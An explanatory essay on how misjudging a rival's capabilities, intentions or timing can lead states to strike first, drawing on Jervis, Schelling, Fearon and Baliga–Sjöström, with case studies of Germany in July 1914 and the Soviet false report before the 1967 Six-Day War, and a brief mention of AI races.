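# How misjudging a rival, including its AI capabilities, can lead to a first strike

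## How a mistaken view of a rival can lead to a first strike

A first strike is the attack that opens a war or a nuclear exchange. States sometimes launch one because their leaders wrongly believe that a rival is about to attack or will soon be too strong to resist. Writers have described fear as a cause of war since Thucydides, who traced the war between Athens and Sparta partly to Spartan alarm at Athens's growing power. Formal analysis began in the late 1950s, when American strategists worried that the United States and the Soviet Union might each attack for fear of a surprise attack by the other. Artificial intelligence (AI) now affects the problem because governments can use it to interpret a rival's actions, and because they may overrate or underrate the power a rival gains from its own AI.

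Scholars distinguish first strikes by what the attacker expects. A state attacks preemptively because it believes its rival is about to strike. A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, though the attacker believes no strike is imminent. Attackers tend to call their strikes preemptive because preemption carries less stigma than prevention, but wars that fit the strict definition of preemption are rare.

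Leaders misperceive a rival when their beliefs about its capabilities, intentions or timing are wrong. In *Misperception and the Causes of War*, Jack Levy (1983) classified the errors that bear most directly on war by whether they concern capabilities or intentions, and whether they concern adversaries or third states that might join in. Some of these errors cause military overconfidence. Others lead a government to threaten or appease the wrong rival, enter an arms race, strike preemptively, or neglect its defences. Timing is a separate question because a rival may be hostile and well armed but have no plan to attack this month, and a growing power may need twenty years to overtake a neighbour that expects it to take five.

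The political scientist Robert Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, judged that leaders overestimate the hostility of others more often than they underestimate it. He thought war is especially likely when a state both exaggerates a rival's hostility and underrates the rival's strength, because war then looks unavoidable and winnable. The two beliefs are logically independent, but Jervis suspected a psychological link between them. He thought that leaders who see no diplomatic way out, and who expect their position to get worse, may persuade themselves that they can win now because the alternative is intolerable.

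He also warned that such errors are hard to prove. Only war reveals the true military balance, and a state's intentions may remain unclear even after all its archives are opened. A leader who thought an attack was probable was not necessarily wrong if none came, just as a forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain is not necessarily wrong if the day stays dry.

### The security dilemma

The security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, often leads states to exaggerate a rival's hostility. Few weapons are purely defensive, and a neighbour cannot see why a government bought them. In 1950, during the Korean War, American troops advanced towards the Yalu River on the Chinese border. Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state, saw no danger that China would intervene to defend itself, because he thought the Chinese understood that the United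 States did not threaten them. When China did intervene, American leaders were still sure that their advance had given no cause for alarm, so they attributed the intervention to unremitting hostility. Jervis observed that governments assume others can see their peaceful motives, and so mistake a frightened response for an aggressive one.

Two models describe how a rivalry can end in war. In the spiral model, each side wrongly believes the other threatens its vital interests and makes threats to protect itself. These threats confirm the other side's fears, even though the two could have settled their differences by compromise. In the deterrence model, war can start when an aggressor underestimates how hard its opponents will fight, perhaps because their concessions looked like weakness. The models imply that a government should reassure a frightened rival but stand firm against an aggressor,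 and either policy does harm if the government misjudges which kind of rival it faces.

Jervis argued that people who disagree about the two models mostly disagree about what a particular rival wants. Governments can seldom settle that question, so he recommended policies that will not fail disastrously if they guess wrong. He wanted states to be ready to fight without alarming a frightened rival, and ready to compromise without emboldening an aggressive one. He conceded that neither officials nor academics had fully worked out how to do this.

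Tension can rise because two rivals' aims conflict, even without a spiral. The United States and Japan exchanged increasingly sharp threats through the 1930s, up to the American oil embargo and the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. Jervis argued that these threats mostly revealed an existing conflict, since Japan would risk defeat rather than give up dominance of China and the United States would fight rather than accept it. Historians disagree about whether the Seven Years' War also arose from a real conflict of aims. Patrice Higonnet held that Britain and France blundered into it over a trivial dispute, and Geoffrey Blainey replied that control of North America had been at stake from the start.

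### Reciprocal fear

Before a suspicious state attacks, it also needs a reason to move before its rival does. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether mutual fear could give even rational opponents such a reason. The argument reappeared as a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980). The chapter begins with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

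A simple game shows how much fear it takes for a state to strike first. The numbers are what one state gains or loses in each of four outcomes, and its rival faces the same numbers.

| | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **State waits** | 0 | −10 |
| **State strikes** | −2 | −6 |

Even a successful first strike leaves the attacker worse off than peace, so each side's only motive to attack is fear of the other. Let *p* be the chance that the rival strikes. Waiting yields −10*p* on average. Striking yields −2(1 − *p*) − 6*p*, or −2 − 4*p*. The two are equal when *p* is 1/3, and above that the state does better to strike. A government can therefore have reason to strike even when it thinks peace is almost twice as likely as attack.

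The threshold for striking first depends on how much the state loses from each of two mistakes. If it attacks a rival that would have waited, it gets −2 instead of 0, a loss of 2. If it waits and the rival strikes, it gets −10 instead of −6, a loss of 4. The state should therefore strike when the odds of an attack exceed 2 to 4, which is a probability of 1/3. Now suppose the state protects its forces, so that it gets −7 instead of −10 if it waits and the rival strikes. Waiting wrongly then loses it 1 instead of 4, and the threshold rises to 2/3. If that payoff were −6, the state would have no reason to strike first, however sure it was that an attack was coming. Protecting its forces so that it gets −7 reduces the first-strike advantage, which is how much better a side fares by attacking first than by absorbing the first attack, from 8 to 5.

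Daniel Ellsberg (1960) called this kind of threshold the "critical risk" in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*. Ellsberg, an economist at the RAND Corporation, which advised the US military, used the idea to criticise a plan to place unprotected, slow-reacting missiles in Europe. The missiles would hardly weaken a Soviet first strike, because Soviet missiles and bombers could destroy them without warning, but they could do great damage in an American first strike. Soviet leaders would have more to lose by waiting and more reason to think the Americans were tempted to strike first, so weapons that seemed to strengthen deterrence could make a frightened opponent more likely to attack. Submarines and mobile or hardened missiles had the opposite effect, because they could survive an attack but would add little to a surprise American one.

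In the game, an error about intentions changes *p*, while an error about capabilities changes the threshold for striking. A government that puts the chance of attack at one half will strike if it believes that being struck first would mean a loss of 10, but will hold back if it knows that the true figure is 7. Errors about timing can change both, because a state values waiting differently if it believes that its forces will be safe next year or that its rival will be ready next week.

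The most extreme of these mistaken views is that war is inevitable. Jervis pointed out that leaders who believe this compare striking first with being struck first, rather than with peace. Thucydides records envoys from Corcyra telling the Athenians that war with Sparta was coming anyway, while Corinthian envoys urged the Spartans not to wait until Athens grew stronger. The wish to avoid a certain loss can add to the pressure to strike. Offered a choice between losing $10 for certain and a 20% chance of losing $55, most people gamble, although the gamble costs more on average. A leader who believes that waiting means certain disaster may likewise attack for a slim chance of escape. Jervis thought situations this bleak were extremely rare. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the chance of war at no more than 50%, and he seems to have meant some kind of armed conflict,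 not nuclear war.

It is harder to tell whether each side's fear of attack keeps increasing the other's, and Schelling was surprised by his own answer. Suppose each side knows that the other has a 20% chance of attacking through accident or irrationality. That is below the 1/3 threshold in the game above, so neither has reason to strike. Each can see that the other has no reason either, and the danger stays at 20%. If one side's chance rises to 40%, its rival attacks in self-defence, and the first side, foreseeing this, attacks too. Schelling found that known risks either stay as they are or lead to certain war, with no gradual escalation in between. In 1989 the political scientist Robert Powell went further and argued that rational adversaries do not fall into this kind of spiral at all. James Fearon noted this objection to Schelling in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995).

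The spiral returns when neither side knows what sort of rival it faces. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) models two leaders who each choose between aggression and peace. Aggression has a cost that differs from leader to leader, and each knows only his own. Suppose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and a leader gains 1 by attacking a peaceful rival and loses 12 by staying peaceful when the rival attacks. The 10% of possible leaders whose cost is below 1 attack whatever they expect the rival to do. A leader with a cost of 2 would stay peaceful if he were sure his rival would too, but a 10% risk of losing 12 is enough to make him attack. The same is true of every leader with a cost between 1 and 2.1, which raises the share of attackers to 21%.

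Every leader can follow this reasoning, so each must now account for a 21% risk of attack. That risk leads leaders whose penalty for aggression is up to 3.3 to attack. The share of leaders who attack rises to 33%, then 46%, 61%, 77% and 95%, until nobody stays peaceful. If the loss from a rival's attack is 6 instead of 12, the same process stops at 20%. Everyone knows that some leaders face a penalty above 6 and would never attack, which keeps trust from falling below a certain level.

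In this model, two peaceful leaders who reason correctly can still attack each other because each is wrong about the particular leader across the border. Jervis had argued in 1978 that spirals occur partly because leaders do not understand them, but these leaders understand the logic perfectly, and their understanding drives the spiral. In earlier work on weapons purchases, *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) proved that a very small chance of facing a truly aggressive rival can make an arms race certain. They also found that if such rivals are rare enough, non-binding talks can bring the probability of an arms race close to zero. They warned that this result may not carry over to attacks, because where the advantage of striking first is large, a state may want to attack even a rival that it expects to stay peaceful, and such talks then do no good.

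### Warnings and false alarms

Leaders estimate *p* largely from warnings, which can be wrong in two ways. In Schelling's illustration, a warning system may mistake a seagull for an attacking plane (a false positive) or an attacking plane for a seagull (a false negative). More money and ingenuity can reduce both errors, but for a given outlay, a government that requires less evidence before it reacts will react to more false alarms.

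Suppose a government faces a real threat on 5% of the occasions when it checks for one. Its warning system detects 90% of real threats and raises a false alarm on 10% of the other occasions. Out of 1,000 occasions, 50 involve a real threat, and the system catches 45 of them. The other 950 produce 95 false alarms. Only 45 of the 140 alarms are genuine, so an alarm means a 32% chance of a real threat. Most alarms are false because harmless occasions are so much more common than dangerous ones. People who hear that a system catches 90% of real threats tend to expect a figure far higher than 32%.

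A state that strikes when the chance of a rival's attack passes 25% would act on all of these alarms, and about two in three of its strikes would be mistakes. The 25% threshold follows from the game above if suffering the first blow means a loss of 12 instead of 10. Cutting the false alarm rate to 2% would leave 19 false alarms and 45 genuine ones, so an alarm would then mean a 70% chance of a real threat.

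A better warning system can reduce mistaken attacks by one state and increase them by another. For the state with the 25% threshold, they fall from 95 to 19 per 1,000 occasions. But a state with a threshold of 2/3 ignores every alarm from the poor system and acts on every alarm from the better one, so its mistaken attacks rise from 0 to 19. Leaders may also stop checking alarms from the better system because they find them more believable.

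Leaders' prior beliefs matter as much as the equipment. If they think the threat is real on 20% of occasions when the true figure is 5%, they will take an alarm from the original system to mean a 69% chance of attack, when the correct figure is still 32%. An exaggerated view of a rival's hostility therefore raises their estimate of the danger, and the alarm then seems to confirm that view.

When Schelling added imperfect warning to his model, it produced the escalation that his simpler game had lacked. A government that grows more afraid can respond on weaker evidence, which protects it against surprise but makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Its rival notices the greater danger and lowers its own standard of evidence, which frightens the first government again. Each adjustment is sensible on its own, but together they raise the risk of war for both. In one version of the model, where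 even a successful surprise attack is worth less than peace, two similar states would be better off if they agreed to have no warning systems at all. Schelling thought this agreement would be hard to enforce, because nobody can observe how long a rival will wait to be sure. He suggested that the richer side might instead pay to improve the other's warning system, since a false alarm could lead the other side to attack it.

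### Why rational states fail to settle

Fear explains why a state might prefer to strike, but not why the two sides fail to reach an agreement that would spare them both the damage of war. Fearon made this failure the central puzzle about war. Suppose that two states dispute something worth 100, that the stronger has an 80% chance of winning a war, and that fighting would do each side damage worth 10. War is then worth 70 to the stronger state and 10 to the weaker, so any settlement that gives the stronger state between 70 and 90 leaves both better off than fighting. Fearon argued that essentially two mechanisms can keep rational leaders from reaching such a settlement.

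Private information can prevent two states from settling a dispute without war. Each state knows more about its own strength and resolve than its rival does, and has an incentive to misrepresent them. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, and the weaker one hasn't seen the other's new weapons and puts its own chance of winning at 50%. After subtracting the losses from fighting, it expects to get 40 from a war, while the stronger state expects 70. No division of the 100 can give both states what they expect from war. The stronger state could display its weapons, but that may help its rival counter them. Just announcing them would prove little, because a bluffing state would make the same announcement.

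The other is the commitment problem, a state's inability to promise credibly that it will not exploit strength it gains later. Suppose the two states divide 100 a year for two years, and a war now would decide who holds everything in both years. Fighting now is worth 150 to the stronger state (80% of 200, less the 10 it loses by fighting). But it expects the weaker state to grow enough by next year to have a 70% chance of winning a war. The growing state could then get 60 by fighting, so it would concede at most 40. Even if it surrenders all 100 this year, the stronger state can hope for only 140 by keeping the peace. The growing state would promise to ask for less next year, but nothing would hold it to that promise. The stronger state therefore attacks to avoid a worse settlement later, even if it has no reason to fear being attacked.

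Some writers add a third cause, stakes that can't be divided, but Powell (2006) argued that this is also a commitment problem. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's account to a race for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. It finds a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence, and gives more weight to the commitment problem than to private information. The essay calls such a war pre-emptive, though an attack meant to stop a rival's future gain in power is preventive unless the attacker also expects an imminent strike.

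War does not require misperception. Japan attacked Russia in 1904 although its army put the chance of victory at fifty-fifty and its navy expected to lose half its ships. Jervis argued that a state may rationally fight a war it will probably lose if the concessions needed to avoid it would be nearly as bad as defeat. A declining state may also attack because it knows exactly how strong its rival will become.

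Misperception extends Fearon's account because it can make a state see a commitment problem where none exists. If the growing state's chance of victory will actually rise only to 40%, its rival can count on at least 50 next year. If the growing state conceded everything this year, the rival would then be no worse off than if it fought, so it would attack only because it overestimated the growing state's future chance of victory. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro later modelled a related danger, in which a state cannot tell whether its rival is secretly arming.

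Misperception also explains why information that should prevent a war sometimes fails to. In Fearon's account, leaders are uncertain because their rivals conceal and bluff, so credible disclosure ought to help. But Jervis described leaders who receive a message and do not take it in. Before the Spanish-American War of 1898, President William McKinley gave a speech containing what he considered a strong warning to Spain of military intervention over Cuba. Spanish officials, who were worried mainly about American aid to the Cuban rebels, searched the speech for references to that aid and passed quickly over the paragraphs McKinley thought vital. Jervis also found that leaders overrate a rival's hostility more often than they underrate it, whereas uncertainty without bias should produce both errors about equally often.

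### Errors that keep the peace

A mistaken view of a rival can also prevent an attack. A weak state may escape invasion because its enemies believe it is strong. Jervis noted that Hitler misjudged the determination of Britain and France, and that understanding them better would have made him more dangerous, since he might have found ways to fight on more favourable terms. Leaders who exaggerate how easily a crisis could get out of control will be slower to start one, so Jervis thought that even unjustified fear might make the world a little more peaceful.

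Uncertainty about a rival's weapons can prevent an attack as well as a mistaken belief can. Baliga and Sjöström considered a small state that may or may not have succeeded in building powerful weapons, and a large state whose motives the small state does not know. A greedy large state wants the small one's resources and will attack only if the small state is probably unarmed. A fearful large state is afraid of the weapons and will attack only if the small state probably has them. Suppose the greedy type attacks when it puts the chance of weapons below 40%, and the fearful type when it puts the chance above 60%. A small state that has a 50% chance of success and reveals nothing is then safe from both. An inspection that established the truth would expose it to attack by the greedy type if it had no weapons and by the fearful type if it had them.

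Doubt about a state's strength doesn't always protect it. If the greedy type attacks whenever it puts the chance that the state is strong below 60%, and the fearful type whenever it puts that chance above 40%, no level of doubt deters both. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) found that a tough stance provokes a tough response when conflict does little damage and the advantage of moving first is large, and that otherwise it tends to make the other side back down. A weak state that passes for a strong one is therefore safer from a rival that covets what it has, but in more danger from one that fears it.

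## Germany's fear of Russia in July 1914

Fear of Russia's future strength helped bring Germany into the First World War. In 1914 Germany and its main ally, Austria-Hungary, faced the Entente, made up of Russia and France, which were allies, and Britain, which had a looser understanding with them. German leaders worried about what Russia's army could do by about 1917, when Russia would complete a programme of rearmament and railway building. They did not expect it to attack in the summer of 1914. In *New Light on 1914?* (2017), Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues disagreed about whether the worry was reasonable and whether it led Germany to seek a war or only to risk one.

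### What German leaders believed

Russia's military programme of 1913–14 aimed to enlarge the peacetime army by 40% and the officer corps by 29% over four years, according to Van Evera's *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War* (1984). Russia was also building railways in Poland, close to the German border. Germany expected to fight on two fronts, and its Schlieffen Plan sent most of the army west to defeat France while Russia was still assembling its forces. Better Russian railways would leave Germany less time to defeat France.

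In May 1914 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, told Gottlieb von Jagow, the head of the Foreign Office, that Germany could still match its enemies but that in two or three years he would not know how to overcome them. By Jagow's later account, Moltke asked him to provoke a war soon. In June the Kaiser reportedly wondered whether it might be better to attack than to wait. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, doubted whether it was worth planting trees on his estate near Berlin, because he expected the Russians to be there in a few years. These leaders saw a commitment problem, because no promise Russia made in 1914 would bind it in 1917.

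### Russia's strength and aims

German leaders were right that Russia was growing but not yet ready to fight. Russia's war minister, Vladimir Sukhomlinov, pretended it was ready. He took a hard line in official meetings and sponsored warlike newspaper articles. One of them, "Russia is Ready, France Must Be Also", caused a stir in Germany in June 1914. A few weeks later he used informal channels to make sure the foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, knew how weak the army was.

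The belief that Germany could not keep up was more doubtful. The historian Niall Ferguson, whose work Trachtenberg reviews, found that Germany spent only 3.5% of its national income on defence just before the war, and that domestic politics rather than a weak economy held spending down. The banker Max Warburg and the shipping magnate Albert Ballin told the Kaiser that there was no hurry because Germany was growing stronger each year relative to its rivals, but they did not convince him. Germany had also helped create the danger it feared, an example of the security dilemma. Van Evera argued that Germany's army expansion after 1912 provoked the larger Russian and French increases that then alarmed it.

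Russia's aims are harder to judge. Prince Lichnowsky, the German ambassador in London, told Jagow during the crisis that Russia's interests lay in the east and that it had no motive for attacking Germany. The historian Stephen Schuker agrees, and calls Germany's belief that a rearmed Russia would turn hostile a paranoid fantasy, since no intelligence supported it. The historian Trachtenberg points to Russian designs on Austria-Hungary. The Russian minister in Belgrade said in 1913 that after Turkey it was Austria's turn, and Sukhomlinov thought Russia needed the Austrian province of Galicia for its security. Jervis, who introduced the debate, thought that German fears did "not look unreasonable".

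The evidence that Russia had ambitions against Austria-Hungary is much stronger than any evidence that it planned to attack Germany. German leaders treated a threat to Austria-Hungary as a threat to Germany because they thought Germany could not keep its place in Europe without its ally.

### The crisis by date

On 28 June a Bosnian Serb assassin killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. Austria-Hungary wanted to punish Serbia, which had Russian support. On 5 and 6 July Germany promised to back Austria whatever it did, an assurance historians call the "blank cheque". According to a diary entry for 5 July, German leaders generally believed that Russia would stay out if Austria moved quickly.

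Bethmann was less sure, and told his secretary, Kurt Riezler, that an attack on Serbia could lead to a world war. On 8 July he reasoned that if war came from the east, Germany would be fighting for Austria rather than asking Austria to fight for Germany, and would have a chance of winning. If Russia or France held back, he thought Germany might still break up the Entente.

On 18 July Jagow wrote to Lichnowsky that Russia was not ready to fight, but that in a few years it would crush Germany by the number of its soldiers. He still hoped to confine the war to Austria and Serbia. He did not want a preventive war, but he thought Germany should not back away from war if it came. Russia's present weakness gave him reason to expect that it would stay out, and to accept war if it did not.

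Austria sent Serbia a harsh ultimatum on 23 July. Over the next two days the Russian government decided to support Serbia and began secret measures that would let it mobilise faster. The first reports of these measures reached Berlin early on 26 July, and by the following afternoon German intelligence had concluded that the preparations were real. German civilian leaders still thought Russia was probably bluffing. Austria declared war on Serbia on 28 July.

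On 29 July Russia announced that it was mobilising against Austria alone, and Britain warned Germany that it would probably join a continental war. At three the next morning Bethmann demanded that Austria accept a negotiated settlement. Trachtenberg thinks the Russian move had changed Bethmann's mind. Van Evera gives more weight to the loss of British neutrality, which made the moment look less favourable for a war.

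Russia's generals were telling their civilian superiors that they had no plan to mobilise against Austria alone, and that improvising one would obstruct a general mobilisation later. They expected Germany to join any war against Austria. General Yanushkevich, the chief of staff, later explained that Russia knew Germany was longing for war before the Russian armament programme was complete. Sazonov feared that Germany could mobilise quietly, and seems to have believed that Russia could do the same. Russia ordered general mobilisation at 6 p.m. on 30 July. The next morning the German ambassador astonished the Russian Foreign Ministry by arriving with one of the red posters announcing it.

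Berlin had reliable confirmation of Russia's general mobilisation by 11.45 a.m. on 31 July. That afternoon Germany gave Russia twelve hours to back down, and on 1 August it mobilised and declared war. It declared war on France two days later and then invaded Belgium.

### Timetables and Liège

The German war plan left Germany almost no time to find out whether Russia meant to attack. Sazonov told the German ambassador on 29 July that the Russian army could stay mobilised for weeks without crossing the frontier. Germany could test that claim only by waiting, and waiting would have ruined the Schlieffen Plan, which depended on Russia being unready while the German army was in France.

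The plan also required German troops to attack as soon as they mobilised. Their route to France ran through Liège, a Belgian fortress city that controlled a vital railway junction. Moltke thought he could take the city with its bridges and tunnels intact only if he surprised the Belgians before they fortified the ground between the forts. The army kept this attack secret even from Bethmann, though he knew that Russian mobilisation would mean war. About a week before Russia mobilised, he said that once it did, Germany could "hardly sit and talk any longer".

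Van Evera calculated that governments detected most secret mobilisation measures within about 6 to 18 hours and responded within a day or two, so mobilising first gained a government at most two to four days. Many leaders thought even this could decide the war. Joseph Joffre, the French chief of staff, warned his cabinet that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed. Erich von Falkenhayn, the Prussian war minister, was less worried, and thought at one point that Germany could start mobilising two or three days after Russia and still finish first.

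Political leaders could still interrupt the military timetable. On 1 August the Kaiser ordered a halt to the deployment in the west because he believed a false report that Britain would keep France neutral. Moltke protested that the army would fall into disorder, but Schuker notes that Moltke had to comply until the report proved false.

### Prevention and preemption

Germany's main motive was preventive. Bethmann admitted this in 1918, when he recalled the army's claim that Germany could still fight a war without being defeated in 1914, but not in two years' time. Germany feared what the balance of power would be in 1917, so an assurance that Russia would not attack in August 1914 would not have removed that fear.

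Van Evera judged the war to be preemptive only "in some modest measure", even though he counted a state as preemptive if it hurried to mobilise first. If a war is preemptive only when the attacker expects to be attacked, the case is weaker still, although the political scientist Dan Reiter includes 1914 among the few preemptive wars. The German army wanted to surprise Liège because Belgium might prepare its defences, not because anyone thought Belgium was about to invade Germany. Bethmann also held his generals back until Russia had mobilised, so that Russia would take the blame, which a government terrified of being attacked first would hardly have done.

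Reciprocal fear is easier to find in Russia. Its leaders had heard German talk of preventive war and mobilised partly because they expected Germany to act on it. Their fear of Germany was well founded, but mobilising gave Germany the occasion to attack.

### The belief that attack had the advantage

Van Evera traced both motives to a single error, which he called the "cult of the offensive". Machine guns, barbed wire, rapid-firing rifles and railways had given defenders a large advantage, as the American Civil War, the Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War had shown, but European generals still insisted that attackers would win quickly. The French general Ferdinand Foch claimed to prove that better guns helped the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and each man fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. At ten shots a minute, they fire 10,000 more.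 This calculation ignores that the defenders are firing from cover at men in the open.

If attack is easy, a small shift in the balance of forces can decide whether a country survives. A Russian army 40% larger then seems to threaten Germany's survival, and a two-day lead in mobilising seems decisive. Van Evera argued that leaders who understood the power of defence could have let Russia's army grow. Germany could have held its western border and fought a limited campaign in the east, and the war might never have spread to France. On this account, misperception explains most of what happened. Jack Snyder, another political scientist, also wrote about the cult of the offensive in 1984 and connected it with relations between armies and their civilian governments.

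Lieber rejected this explanation in *The New History of World War I and What It Means* (2007). He concluded that German leaders did not misjudge modern war, had no bold plan for a quick victory, and did not attack for fear that their enemies would move first. The historian Stig Förster found evidence consistent with this conclusion. Moltke predicted in 1905 that a war with France alone would be a "long and tedious struggle" that would exhaust Germany even if it won. General Staff studies concluded that the army could not surround and destroy the French as the Schlieffen Plan required. On the night of 30 July 1914, Moltke told his adjutant that the conflict would become a world war whose end nobody could foresee, and broke down in tears. Snyder and Lieber continued the argument in *Defensive Realism and the "New" History of World War I* (2008).

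Not all German officers were as gloomy as Moltke. The Bavarian ambassador in Berlin reported during the crisis that the General Staff expected to defeat France within four weeks. Moltke's pessimism is also consistent with part of Van Evera's argument. He doubted that Germany would win quickly but still believed that a larger Russian army would overwhelm it in a few years, which assumes that numbers would beat a well-defended front.

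### A deliberate war or a failed gamble

The German historian Fritz Fischer attributed the war more to ambition than to error. In books published in 1961 and 1969, he argued that German leaders used the assassination to start a war they already wanted, to pursue world power and ease social conflict at home. On this reading, their main mistake was expecting an easy victory.

Trachtenberg checked some of Fischer's sources and found serious faults. Fischer quoted Bethmann as accepting on 30 July that Russia's general mobilisation was understandable. But Bethmann was summarising Sazonov's defence of the earlier, partial mobilisation, and news of the general one did not reach Berlin until the next day. Schuker considers many of Trachtenberg's objections minor and thinks much of Fischer's case survives. Few historians still accept Fischer's argument about social conflict, and Bethmann expected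 a war to strengthen the socialists.

The political scientist Dale Copeland also argues that Germany intended war, but not for domestic reasons. In his account, German leaders by June 1914 preferred a continental war, with Austria on their side, to any peaceful outcome. They had restrained Austria in the Balkan crisis of 1912–13, when their own preparations were incomplete, but urged it on in 1914. They declared war on Russia weeks before they expected to fight it, which ended any chance of a deal between Russia and Austria. When the Kaiser halted the western deployment on 1 August, Moltke complained that all they needed now was for Russia to back off as well. He may only have feared more disruption to his plans, but the remark is hard to reconcile with a wish for peace. If Copeland is right, misperception explains very little of the July Crisis itself, and matters only if Germany's long-term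 forecast about Russia was wrong.

Trachtenberg sees Germany's policy as a gamble that failed. He argues that leaders understood what mobilisation meant, so military schedules did not force them into war. German leaders would have liked Austria to crush Serbia without a wider war, and they pressed on because they thought Russia was bluffing. That error explains how the crisis went so far, but not the final step, which they took after they had stopped believing this. Russia's military measures persuaded Bethmann that he should seek a settlement, but also gave him reason to think Russia was so hostile that Germany might do better to fight at once. Lebow (2014), in *What can international relations theory learn from the origins of World War I?*, observed that leaders tend to overrate their ability to predict events and control risks, which fits Trachtenberg's account of Bethmann better than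 Copeland's.

The records of July support Trachtenberg's account of the early weeks, when German leaders repeatedly said Russia might stay out. Copeland's case is stronger for the last two days, when Germany did little to keep talks going. Neither account can settle whether the fear behind German policy was justified, because Russia never finished its army programme in peacetime and nobody can know what it would have done with the larger army.

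## The false report before the Six-Day War of 1967

The crisis of 1967 began with a false belief about the present, which could be checked, unlike German leaders' fears about the future in 1914. Egypt's chief of staff found the belief to be wrong within two days. On 13 May the Soviet Union told Egypt that Israel was massing troops to attack Syria. Egypt sent its army towards Israel, expelled the United Nations (UN) force on the border and closed a strait to Israeli ships. On 5 June Israel attacked and destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the ground.

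### The report and the check

Syria was backing guerrilla raids into Israel, and Israel was retaliating. On 7 April Israeli aircraft struck deeper into Syria than ever before, and on 12 May the prime minister, Levi Eshkol, warned Syria of severe action if the raids went on. Egypt had signed a defence pact with Syria the previous November.

According to Elbahtimy's *Did the Soviet Union Deliberately Instigate the 1967 War*, the Soviet warning reached Egypt through at least three channels. Soviet officials told Anwar Sadat, the speaker of Egypt's parliament, as he was passing through Moscow, and told Egyptian intelligence and the foreign ministry in Cairo. They put the Israeli force at about 11 brigades. Parker, who was political counsellor at the American embassy in Cairo during the crisis, gives a range of 10 to 13 in *The June War* (1992), depending on the source.

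In *Soviet Policy and the 1967 Arab-Israeli War* (1970), analysts at the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) examined an Egyptian message sent from Moscow on 13 May. They wrote that it dated the reported attack to between 17 and 21 May and passed on Soviet advice to stay calm and avoid a fight. They concluded that the report was untrue. Israel did not reinforce its borders or mobilise its reserves until after Egypt had begun its own build-up.

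General Muhammad Fawzi, the Egyptian chief of staff, went to Syria on 14 May and came back the next day. He told Field Marshal Abdel Hakim Amer, who ran the armed forces, that he had found no sign of Israeli troop concentrations and that the Syrians were not on the alert he would have expected. Amer showed no reaction, and Fawzi began to suspect that the Israeli brigades were not Amer's main reason for mobilising. Israel, the United States and the UN secretary-general also denied the report. Parker points out that Egypt could have claimed on 15 or 16 May that its troops had scared Israel off.

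### Why Nasser acted anyway

Parker found two explanations equally plausible. President Gamal Abdel Nasser may have wanted a pretext. Fawzi recalled that Nasser and Amer had both told him before 1967 that they would seize any chance to remove the UN force, and on 26 May Nasser said in a speech that the right time had come when Syria was threatened. Alternatively, Nasser may have believed the report and improvised, encouraged by Arab acclaim for his first moves. On 22 May he had told air force officers that Egypt had no plan before 13 May, and most of his associates' testimony supports that claim.

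The report was also easy to believe. Western correspondents in Israel expected an attack on Syria sooner or later, and Eshkol had publicly threatened one. Fawzi could confirm on his visit that no brigades were waiting at the border, but not that Israel had given up the idea of a reprisal.

Sources disagree about how much the report mattered. Karsh (2017) argues in *An Inevitable Conflict* that another Arab-Israeli war was already "a foregone conclusion". Israeli intelligence did not think so at the time. According to a study from INSS (2018), an Israeli security institute, intelligence chief Aharon Yariv believed that Egypt was too deeply involved in a war in Yemen to want another, though he admitted that things could get worse before 1970. The CIA analysts thought the report played a major role because it triggered the mobilisation. Even if Karsh is right about the long run, nobody has shown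 that war would have come in June 1967 without the report.

### Sinai and the Straits of Tiran

Egyptian troops began moving into the Sinai peninsula on 14 May. Amer told the Soviets that the purpose was to deter Israel from attacking Syria. Nasser had done the same in 1960, during similar tension on the Syrian border, and no war had followed. But Israel was not preparing an attack, and a deployment meant to deter one looked to Israel like a new threat, as the security dilemma would predict.

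On 16 May Egypt asked the UN force of about 3,500 troops to redeploy, and two days later told it to leave altogether. The secretary-general, U Thant, agreed. The CIA's Board of National Estimates judged in *The Middle Eastern Crisis* (1967) that Nasser had probably not expected the troops to go so quickly. Their departure left Egypt in control of Sharm el-Sheikh, which overlooks the Straits of Tiran, Israel's only outlet to the Red Sea. On 22 May Nasser closed the straits to Israeli ships and any others carrying strategic goods to Israel.

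Nasser knew that Israel would regard this as grounds for war. Accounts of the odds he gave for war range from 50% to 100%, and Parker concluded that he judged the chance of war correctly but misjudged his chance of winning. The CIA analysts suspected that, despite his speeches, he did not expect an attack and hoped for a large political gain at modest risk.

Nasser overrated his army. In December 1966 Egyptian staff officers reported that Egypt could not fight Israel while a third of its forces were in Yemen, but Amer seems not to have acted on the report. Nasser may also have overrated his ally. His war minister, Shams Badran, visited Moscow from 25 to 28 May, and Egypt's ambassador there later said that Badran had come home wrongly convinced that the Soviets would help in a war. As Badran left, the Soviet defence minister told him not to worry about the Americans, apparently to console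 him for the weapons he had failed to get.

### Why Moscow sent the warning

Soviet officials told Parker in 1990 that the warning was an honest error. They said their intelligence system had contained such a report, which nobody had evaluated properly and which senior people believed because it fitted their view of Israel. The Soviet leader, Brezhnev (1967), gave a compatible account in *On Soviet Policy following the Israeli Aggression in the Middle East*, a speech to a closed party meeting ten days after the war. He said that reports of a planned Israeli attack arrived in mid-May and that the leadership decided to warn Egypt and Syria. The historian Isabella Ginor, quoted in the Wilson Center's *Brezhnev's Secret Six-Day War Speech*, cautions that he was defending his own role.

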